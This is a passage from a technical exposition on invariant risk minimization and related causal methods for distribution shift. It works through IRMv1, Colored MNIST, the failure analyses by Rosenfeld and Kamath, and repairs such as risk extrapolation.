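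*Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) extends anchor regression from predicting an average to predicting a whole distribution, so it also works for outcomes that are not normally distributed.

Nonlinear relations are harder to handle. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggested replacing $bX$ with a nonlinear function and keeping the penalty, but they could only conjecture that the result would be similarly robust. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the difficulty. A shift can push $X$ outside the range seen in training. Many functions fit the training data equally well but disagree beyond that range, so no method can find the best one without a strong assumption about how the function continues. The paper's method, NILE, assumes that it continues in a straight line. Linear models avoid this problem because two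 distinct values of $X$ determine the whole line.

Londschien and colleagues ran the largest test of anchor regression so far, using records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney failure and the blood levels of two substances that doctors use to monitor these conditions. They tested both the linear method and a new version that adds the anchor penalty to boosted decision trees, which sum the predictions of many small trees. Trees predict a constant value outside the training range, which is conservative but does not guarantee robustness to shifts.

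For the main comparison, the researchers kept three databases out of training because they expected these to differ most: one from a Chinese children's hospital, one of Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one from hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. The anchor penalty improved predictions mainly for the databases least like the training data. This matches the theory and contrasts with earlier work on intensive-care data, which found little benefit from many other methods designed for new hospitals. One of the inventors of anchor regression took part in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

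Londschien and colleagues also found that local data can replace this kind of protection. When a hospital has data on very few of its own patients, the model trained elsewhere works best. With more patients, it is better to refit that model to the local data, and with enough of them, training on the hospital's own records alone works best.

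## Arjovsky et al. (2019): learning invariant features with neural networks

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression need meaningful variables that have already been measured, so neither suits photographs, where the measured variables are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues addressed this problem in a July 2019 preprint, which they revised in March 2020 and which is often cited with the later year. They assume that the causal relations are between the things in the scene, such as the cow and the pasture. A model therefore has to compute an approximate representation of those things from the pixels before it can find a stable relation to the label.

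Arjovsky et al. replaced ICP's search over subsets of variables with a search over representations. A network can learn a representation by gradient descent, which avoids testing every subset when the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) credit this change with making the idea applicable to areas such as computer vision, where the causal features are not directly observed.

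### Features with one best classifier

The model has two parts: the representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e.$$

One could check this by freezing the features and training a separate classifier on them in each environment. If the only feature were the colour of the landscape, the classifiers would differ between countries where different shares of cows stand on grass, whereas if it were the animal's shape, they should be the same.

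For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier outputs the average of the label given the features. The definition then requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both environments. The spread of the label around its average may still vary. Arjovsky and colleagues compare such features to the variables in a physical law. It is hard to say what causes what in the ideal gas law, but the law holds in every laboratory, and they regard this kind of stability as the main feature of causation.

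A representation that outputs zero for every picture can also meet the definition, so invariance isn't enough. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk in training:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e.$$

This is a bilevel optimization problem. Whenever $\Phi$ changes, checking the constraint requires solving a new training problem in each environment, which is impractical for a neural network trained in many thousands of small steps.

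### From two levels to one penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues derive a cheaper version, called IRMv1. They begin by turning the constraint into a penalty:

$$\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e).$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

They work out $D$ for least squares, where the best classifier has a formula, $w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. The obvious choice is the squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$, but it behaves badly even on the three-variable example, with its toxin exposure $X_1$, illness $Y$ and instrument reading $X_2$. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction uses the exposure alone. For any $c$ other than zero, the squared distance is

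$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

At $c = 0$, the representation no longer contains the instrument and the distance is zero. When $c$ is close to zero but not equal to it, the distance is very large, because the best classifier compensates for the small $c$ with a large weight. With $s = 10$, the distance is about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and 1.7 at $c = 1$, and it keeps falling as $c$ grows. Gradient descent would therefore increase $c$ and move away from the solution at $c = 0$.

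The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so they multiply it out and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

$$D_{\text{lin}} = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \right\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $c^2s^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does. In general it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

The network can still shrink $D_{\text{lin}}$ without changing its predictions. If it multiplies its features by 0.01 and its classifier by 100, $D_{\text{lin}}$ falls by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by holding the classifier fixed and training only the representation. This doesn't limit which predictors the network can learn, since the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

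The fixed classifier can even be the number 1. Let $v$ be the list of weights that a linear model ends up giving to its inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for convex and differentiable risks, $v$ splits into some representation and a classifier that is optimal for it in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when we multiply all the predictions by a common factor. So it is enough for $\Phi$ to output the prediction itself and for $w$ to be a "dummy" classifier that multiplies it by 1.

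With a single output and squared error, $D_{\text{lin}}$ is a quarter of the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. That derivative exists for other losses too, and this gives the final form:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2. \tag{IRMv1}$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole network. The penalty is large if scaling all the outputs up or down would noticeably reduce the error in some environment. To estimate the penalty from small batches, one multiplies the derivatives from two separate batches, because squaring one noisy derivative would overstate it. The computation takes a few lines of code.

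IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would lower the risk, whereas the original definition compares $w$ with every possible classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that minimizing the risk would usually exclude predictors that pass this weaker test but don't meet the definition, and left open whether any would remain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that this gap can make the method fail even on very simple problems.

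### The penalty on the three-variable example

For the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, the derivative in an environment with variance $s$ is

$$g_s = 2b^2 - 2s\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big].$$

The weights from pooled training, 1/16 and 15/16, give $g_{10} \approx +0.59$ and $g_{20} \approx -0.59$. Slightly smaller predictions would do better in the first environment, and slightly larger ones in the second. Pooled training stops at these weights because the two derivatives cancel. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, so both increase the penalty.

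$g_s$ is zero at both values of $s$ only if $b^2$ and the square bracket are both zero. This requires $b = 0$ and either $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, so only the zero predictor and $X_1$ alone have zero penalty. The zero predictor has a total risk of 60 over the two environments and $X_1$ alone has 30, so minimizing the risk term selects $X_1$.

This is exact only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the rule that minimizes the objective still has a weight of about 0.24 on the instrument. At 100,000, the setting in the paper's sample code, the weight is about 0.06. If the instrument's scale is reversed at $s = 10$, this second rule has a squared error of 11.2, compared with 10 for $X_1$ alone and 73.6 for the pooled rule.

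The weight falls slowly because a rule with a little weight on the instrument incurs very little penalty. For each environment, the rules with a derivative of zero form an ellipse in the plane of possible weights. The ellipses for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ touch at $X_1$ alone without crossing, so such a rule lies close to both.

Another difficulty is that, with a large $\lambda$, training that starts near the zero predictor can get stuck, because every route from there to $X_1$ passes through penalized rules. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result depends on where training starts. Their sample code starts with every weight at 1.

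### Why other methods miss the exposure

Arjovsky and colleagues compare IRM with four existing approaches on this example. With linear rules and unlimited data, each approach gives the following weights and squared errors.

| Method | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Error at $s = 10$ | Error at $s = 20$ | Error at $s = 10$, $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
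| Worst-case training | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75.3 |
| Worst-case training with baselines | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 70.3 |
| Matching feature distributions | 0, 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| ICP's residual test | 0, 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| IRM | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Worst-case training, also called robust optimization, minimizes the largest error over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, its solution also fits some weighted average of those environments. In this example, any such average gives the instrument a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment doesn't dominate, but using the variance of $Y$ as the baseline only moves the solution from one end of that range to the other. Ahuja and colleagues note that the approach assumes the test distribution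 is a mixture of the training distributions, and no mixture of these two contains a broken instrument.

Methods for domain adaptation often look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but here the only such linear feature is zero. Researchers usually justify these methods with a bound on the error in the new environment. The bound has three terms: the error in the old environment, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error across both environments that any classifier using those features could reach. The methods reduce the first two terms and treat the third as a constant, although it depends on the features and can grow as the others shrink.

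ICP rejects the true cause because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. IRM accepts it because it compares only averages.

Arjovsky and colleagues also claim that in this example robust training works well only for noise levels between those in training, while IRM works well at every noise level. This is misleading, because if only $s$ changes, the pooled rule has a smaller error than $X_1$ alone whenever $s$ is above about 0.88. IRM's rule is useful here only if the instrument itself might change.

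### The linear theorem

Low risk in training, together with invariance across all environments, implies low risk in all of them. The difficulty is that one can test for invariance only in the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear models about when invariance there carries over to the rest. They assume that

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

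The learner observes only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. $Z_1$ has a fixed relation to the label, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. Some linear function of $X$ must recover $Z_1$. The set-up is a simplified, linear version of an image whose pixels mix an animal with its background.

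Suppose $X$ has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them (its rank). The theorem says that if the representation elicits an invariant predictor in more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments, the predictor is invariant in all environments. (The theorem's own wording is "at least" this many, but the condition it relies on asks for more.) With 100 dimensions, a representation of rank 1 needs 200 environments, rank 10 needs 101 and rank 50 needs 53. Representations that discard less information therefore need fewer environments. Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, this one doesn't require normally distributed data, particular kinds of intervention or even a causal graph.

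"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e],$$

one from each environment, must span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost every choice of covariance matrices satisfies this, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because real environments may differ in one systematic way, and such differences can fall among the exceptions. Their own example does. If only $s$ changes, then for $x = (x_1, 0)$ the vectors are $s(x_1, x_1 - 1)$, which all lie on one line however many values of $s$ one collects. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the three-variable example with environments of this kind, although IRM finds the right rule there from two.

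Arjovsky and colleagues call the required number of environments pessimistic, since it grows with the size of the input, and point out that two were enough in their experiments. They tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations by arguing that each environment would remove one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, but they could not state a suitable condition and prove that it usually holds. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also describes the result as one for linear representations with linear classifiers. The method therefore had no guarantee for neural networks, the models it was meant for. In a later note on the paper's web page, Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up.

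### Simulated linear data

In their first experiment, Arjovsky et al. extended the three-variable example to ten dimensions each for the causes and the effects of $Y$. They tried eight set-ups, which differed in whether the variables were mixed together, whether a hidden variable confounded them, and whether the noise that varied between environments was in $Y$ or in its effects. Each set-up had three training environments with 1,000 samples each, and they used one environment to choose $\lambda$.

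Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM estimated the weights on the causes and the effects most accurately in all eight set-ups, in most cases with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the causes, as it tends to do. The comparison with ICP is somewhat unfair, because ICP's assumptions hold in only one set-up, the one with unmixed variables, no hidden confounder and constant noise in $Y$. The results with a hidden confounder are more impressive, because the confounder also violates an assumption of the IRM theorem.

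### Colored MNIST

In their second experiment, Colored MNIST, they trained neural networks on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled each picture 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each picture red or green to match its final label, but gave the other colour to a share of the pictures that varied between environments.

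| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Accuracy using colour alone | Accuracy using digit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |

The causal order is the same as in the toxin example: the digit determines the label and the label determines the colour, each with some noise. When the digit and the colour disagree, the colour is the better guide in both training environments, so the most accurate rule in training ignores the digit. But that rule's accuracy is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, and IRM can detect the difference.

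They trained small networks ten times with each method. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 (0.2) | 17.1 (0.6) |
| IRM | 70.8 (0.9) | 66.9 (2.5) |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5 (0.2) | 73.0 (0.4) |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

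ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours switched. Its training accuracy of 87.4% must include some memorized examples, because no rule can exceed 85% on new pictures from the training environments. IRM scored nearly 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher at test. The grayscale network is an oracle, because removing the colour requires knowing beforehand that colour is the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the grayscale network beats IRM only slightly, but the gap at test is 6 points.

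IRM did not completely remove the network's dependence on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were much closer together than with ERM, but they still separated at extreme outputs. Few pictures produce such outputs, and the researchers suspect there were too few to estimate the difference well.

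The experiment shows that, with only two environments, the penalty can make a neural network rely less on a cue that is more informative than the intended one. The result depends on the label noise. Without it, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and ERM with enough data would probably learn to use the digit. Photographs of cows and camels are closer to that noiseless case, so Colored MNIST is weak evidence about whether IRM would help with them.

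Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distribution of the features given the label could solve Colored MNIST equally well, because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in all three environments. Matching would fail if one environment had more 1s and another more 4s. Features that distinguish a 1 from a 4 would then have different distributions among pictures with the label 0, even though the relation between digit and label hadn't changed. They prove in an appendix that when only the distribution of a discrete input changes, this kind of matching almost always rules out every useful invariant representation, including the unaltered input.

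### Do pictures cause their labels?

The paper ends with a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that predicting annotators' labels is causal prediction. He adds that projects often have several people label each picture, so the picture nearly determines the label. If the same process produces the labels in every environment, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same everywhere. Irma concludes that ERM then has a great chance of succeeding, which would explain why it works so well in practice.

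They attribute the contrary view to Schölkopf, who treats digit recognition as anti-causal. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) develop this view in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* and claim that most machine learning tasks are anti-causal. The cause of a written 7 is a state of the writer's brain, and the label "7" covers many such states, including some that lead to a 7 with a dash through it. If a network is trained only on undashed 7s, its training data don't determine how it should classify a dashed one. Kilbertus et al. expect a model fitted to limited data in the causal direction to extend fairly well to new inputs, because natural mechanisms tend to be simple. Running a mechanism backwards can be much harder, just as factoring the product of two primes is much harder than multiplying them.

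Kilbertus and colleagues therefore want a recognition system to contain a model of how causes produce images. Given a picture of a cat, the system could run a graphics program over a library of objects until one reproduced the picture, and then return that object's name. They concede that anti-causal learning often works well when one wants only a coarse property, such as which digit an image shows, and when the test data resemble the training data.

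As with the X-rays, the causal direction depends on where the label came from. Suppose someone writes a careless 1 that everyone reads as a 7. If the label records what the writer intended, it is 1, and the best guess at it depends on how common 1s and 7s are. If the label comes from annotators, it is 7 however common each digit is. Eric's view seems right for most large image collections, where people labelled pictures that already existed.

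If the picture determines the label, the unaltered picture is already an invariant representation, and IRM can help only with the problems of limited data. Irma expects IRM to be more useful for anti-causal tasks, where the label determines the picture and $P(Y \mid X)$ can change. But if tumours are more common at one hospital than another, IRM would reject even a feature that tumours affect in the same way at both, unless that feature identifies tumours perfectly. Her expectation is reasonable only if the label's frequency is about the same in every environment.

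Even if Eric is right, ERM can fail when data are scarce. Irma points out that a network with more parameters than examples can fit its training data in many ways, and that training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. In her example, the label is a million times a combination of its causes, and its effects are about a million times larger than the label. Predicting the label from its effects therefore takes far smaller weights than predicting it from its causes, so training tends to produce a network that relies on the effects. Since the scale of the effects differs between environments, an invariance penalty could detect the problem.

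A model can also be too simple for invariance to help. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is normally distributed around zero, the only invariant linear rule is to always predict zero, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. In such cases Eric would use cross-validation to reduce $\lambda$ and fall back on ERM. He also thinks ERM is enough when the model can represent a rule that makes no errors, since that rule is optimal in every environment, but finding it with ERM would take data from a great many environments.

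## When invariant risk minimization fails, and the attempts to repair it

IRM checks for invariance only in the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that a predictor can pass this check and still rely on features that change elsewhere. In practice, IRM replaces the check with a penalty that tests whether rescaling the output would lower the risk. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that this penalty can accept predictors that the original definition rules out. Researchers have proposed many variants of IRM since 2020, and it helps to ask which of these problems each one solves.

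### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a simple classification problem. The label $Y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise, and it generates two groups of features:

$$Z_c \sim N(Y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad Z_e \sim N(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $Z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $Z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The model receives a function of all these features that loses no information. It has unlimited data from $E$ training environments, so any failure comes from the method.

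When that function is linear and $E > d_e$, every useful linear predictor that meets IRM's definition ignores the environmental features, except in some special cases. If instead $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor meets the definition, uses environmental features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes risk among the predictors that meet its definition, so in this case it relies on features that can change.

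A small example with made-up numbers shows why. Let all the variances be 1 and the two labels equally common. The one invariant feature has a mean of 1 when $Y = 1$ and −1 when $Y = -1$. When $Y = 1$, the two environmental features, A and B, have means of 2 and 1 in the first training environment and 1 and 2 in the second. These means change sign when $Y = -1$.

The best weight on a normally distributed feature in such a problem is twice its mean divided by its variance. The best weights on A and B are therefore 4 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 4 in the second, so a representation that contains A and B separately violates IRM's constraint. But the sum A + B has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both and it satisfies the constraint.

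| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy if A and B have means −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| A + B | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Invariant feature and A + B | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three predictors meet IRM's definition, and the last has the lowest risk in training. The middle row illustrates another of the paper's theorems, that a predictor using only environmental features can meet the definition and beat the best invariant predictor. The environmental features must be informative enough, which is more likely when $E$ is much smaller than $d_e$.

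The general proof depends on finding a weighted sum of the environmental features whose best weight is the same in every environment. Each environment contributes one linear equation and each feature one unknown, so a solution exists whenever there are at least as many features as environments. With one more environment than features, there is usually no solution. In a third environment where A and B both had a mean of 2, the sum's best weight would be 4, and IRM would reject the sum.

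Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem doesn't cover cases with fewer environments than it requires. In this model, the number needed does grow with the number of environmental dimensions. Colored MNIST has one such dimension, the colour, and two training environments, so it has enough. Backgrounds in photographs vary in far more ways, and few data sets have more than a handful of environments. More precisely, the number needed depends on how many independent directions the environments differ in. If the variances were equal and all the environmental means lay along one line, two environments with different means would be enough.

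### Invariant only near the training data

With more training environments, a linear model has fewer ways to rely on spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that the same would be broadly true of nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it isn't, by constructing a predictor whose IRM penalty is almost zero in training but which behaves like an ERM predictor in environments far from the training ones.

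The construction uses a fact about high-dimensional normal distributions, which is that nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from the mean. If there are $d_e$ environmental features with variance 1, that distance is close to $\sqrt{d_e}$. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1, around the mean of each class in each training environment. The fraction of training examples that fall outside all the balls is at most

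$$p = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

The representation outputs only the invariant features for examples inside any ball, and all features for examples outside the balls. The classifier on top uses ERM's weights, so the predictor matches the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor elsewhere.

With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the typical distance from the mean is about 32 and the radius is about 39. The formula gives a $p$ of about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRM penalty is roughly proportional to $p^2$, so it is negligible. No realistic training set would contain an example outside the balls.

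If a new environment's means are 30 units away from all the training means, the squared distance from a new example to a training mean averages about 1,900, with a standard deviation of about 75. The squared radius is 1,500, so almost every example lands outside that radius, and the predictor behaves like ERM. The theorem uses a cruder bound, which for these numbers becomes useful only at a distance of about 100 units. If the new means are that far away and the environmental features' correlation with the label has also reversed strongly enough, the theorem implies an error rate above 97.5% minus a small correction.

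Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve" on ERM. This conclusion is stronger than their theorem, which shows that a bad solution exists and scores well but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The construction also applies to any other method that evaluates predictors only by their behaviour on the training distribution and allows them to be arbitrary functions. Christiansen and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with regression outside the range of the training data.

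Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap with the new one, so that the representation can in effect memorize where the training data lie. They also cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who argue in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment, so a predictor can't treat the test pictures as unfamiliar, and IRM can have an advantage.

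### What the practical penalty lets through

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour. Each is a noisy copy of the label $Y$, which is 1 or −1. The digit bit is wrong with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the colour bit is wrong with a probability $\beta$ that varies between environments. Since there are no images to process and no sampling error, any failure comes from the objective.

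Take predictors of the form $pX_1 + qX_2$ and squared error, and let $c = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $d = 1 - 2\beta$ be the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when

$$p^2 + q^2 + 2pqcd = pc + qd.$$

Both sides are linear in $d$. If they agree in two environments with different values of $d$, they agree for every $d$, which requires

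$$q(2pc - 1) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^2 + q^2 = pc.$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the two predictors one would want, which are always predicting zero and using the digit with its best weight, $p = c$. But $p = 1/(2c)$ also works, with

$$q = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4c^2}}.$$

These extra predictors use the colour, and they exist when the digit bit is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time or more than 85.4% of the time. Kamath and colleagues first found the 14.6% cutoff numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, sent them an analysis that explains it. The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the extra predictors don't exist there and IRMv1 agrees with the full definition.

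Kamath and colleagues lowered the noise to 10%. The colour was wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table lists the weights and half the expected squared error.

| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM, original definition | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
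| IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor it lists has a loss of 0.30.)

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ERM does because its penalty depends only on an average in which errors can cancel. When the digit and the colour both point to 1, the predictor outputs 0.96, but the true average of $Y$ is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The output is too high in the common case and too low in the rare one. Rescaling it would reduce one error but increase the other, and these effects cancel, so the derivative used in the penalty is zero. The predictor fails the original definition, under which the averages are compared separately for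 each case.

Adding more training environments doesn't help if the colour is wrong less than about 28% of the time in each. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution steadily from ERM's towards the bad solution. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss at 5% label noise.

In this example, IRMv1 harms the predictor's confidence. All three useful predictors choose the label that the digit indicates, so they are all right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test. IRMv1's predictor has a higher loss than ERM's because it is less confident when the digit is right and more confident when the digit is wrong. That matters if someone uses the outputs as probabilities, but it is a milder failure than in Rosenfeld and colleagues' example, where the predictions flip.

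The researchers also trained networks on the coloured digits with 100 random combinations of settings. On the original problem, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss. With 10% noise, the two did about equally well, so IRMv1's predicted disadvantage didn't fully appear. The disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the grayscale picture and the colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

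A more practical problem is that Arjovsky and colleagues had picked IRM's settings using its accuracy in the test environment as well as in training. In these runs, Kamath and colleagues instead picked the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, and it did notably worse on the original test than a model that always predicts zero.

### Trouble with the definition itself

Even the full definition can lead to a poor choice if several predictors satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. A number $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3 distinguishes the environments. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so using either input by itself is invariant, but using both is not.

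The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second, although the first has the smaller worst-case loss. The relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same in every environment, but how often $X_2$ is zero varies, and so does how often it is useful.

Requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment would avoid this, but it would rule out every predictor if the label were more common in one environment than in another, as pneumonia was at Mount Sinai. Kamath and colleagues reasonably say that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the possible environments.

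They also show that invariance across almost any two training environments carries over to new ones if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment. An analytic function is a smooth function whose behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere. Continuity is not enough, because the probabilities could behave differently just outside the training range. For the practical penalty, their proof requires a continuum of training environments.

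Exact invariance is very sensitive to sampling noise. In a version of the two-bit problem with three environments, IRM finds the right predictor when the digit is wrong exactly 25% of the time in each. If the three rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as they might be in a finite sample, and the colour's rates also shift slightly, only the predictor that always outputs zero has zero penalty. IRMv1 still gives a sensible predictor with a moderate $\lambda$, but the predictor abruptly collapses to zero once $\lambda$ grows large enough. So $\lambda$ must be large enough for the penalty to have an effect but small enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

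### Equalizing the risks

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) replace IRM's penalty with a simpler one, the variance of the risks across environments:

$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big).$$

A predictor that relies on an unstable cue will usually do better in some training environments than in others, and this penalty discourages that.

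Risk extrapolation solves the two-bit problem. Among predictors of the form $pX_1 + qX_2$, the risk is the same in both training environments only if $q = 0$ or $p = 1/c$, and $p = 1/c$ gives a higher risk. With a large $\lambda$, the method therefore uses only the digit, with a weight of 0.8.

The toxin example shows the price. The variance $s$ of the noise in $Y$ differs between the training environments, so even the right rule, $X_1$ alone, has unequal errors. The error of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

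$$s\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2,$$

which is the same in both environments only when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With a large $\lambda$, risk extrapolation would rely entirely on the instrument, the one input it should avoid. Rosenfeld and colleagues identify the underlying assumption, which is that the spread of the label around its average is invariant too.

They also extend their theorems to this method. If the environmental variances are equal, the linear failure result still applies, because a feature such as A + B gives the same risk in every training environment. If the variances differ, one can look for a weighted sum that gives equal error rates. The result for the predictor built from balls also applies, because that predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a fraction $p$ of the training data, so the variance of its error rates is at most $p^2/4$.

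The linear results apply directly to a method by Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), whose penalty is zero whenever a predictor meets IRM's definition. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that similar arguments work for several other alternatives from 2020. They give no corollary for the game formulation or the later repairs described below, although the example with A and B can be used to check some of those.

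### Enforcing the definition more fully

Ahuja and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) avoids IRM's two-level problem by giving each environment its own classifier and predicting with their average. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the predictors at equilibrium, where no such adjustment lowers the risk, are the invariant ones.

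This makes the search easier without changing its target. A predictor that uses A + B meets IRM's definition, so it should be an equilibrium too.

Calibration is another way to enforce IRM's definition. A predictor is calibrated if $Y$ averages 0.3 among the examples for which it outputs 0.3, and likewise for every other output. *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) requires calibration in every training environment. For the usual losses, a derivation in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) implies that this requirement is equivalent to IRM's full definition, once the outputs are expressed as predicted averages.

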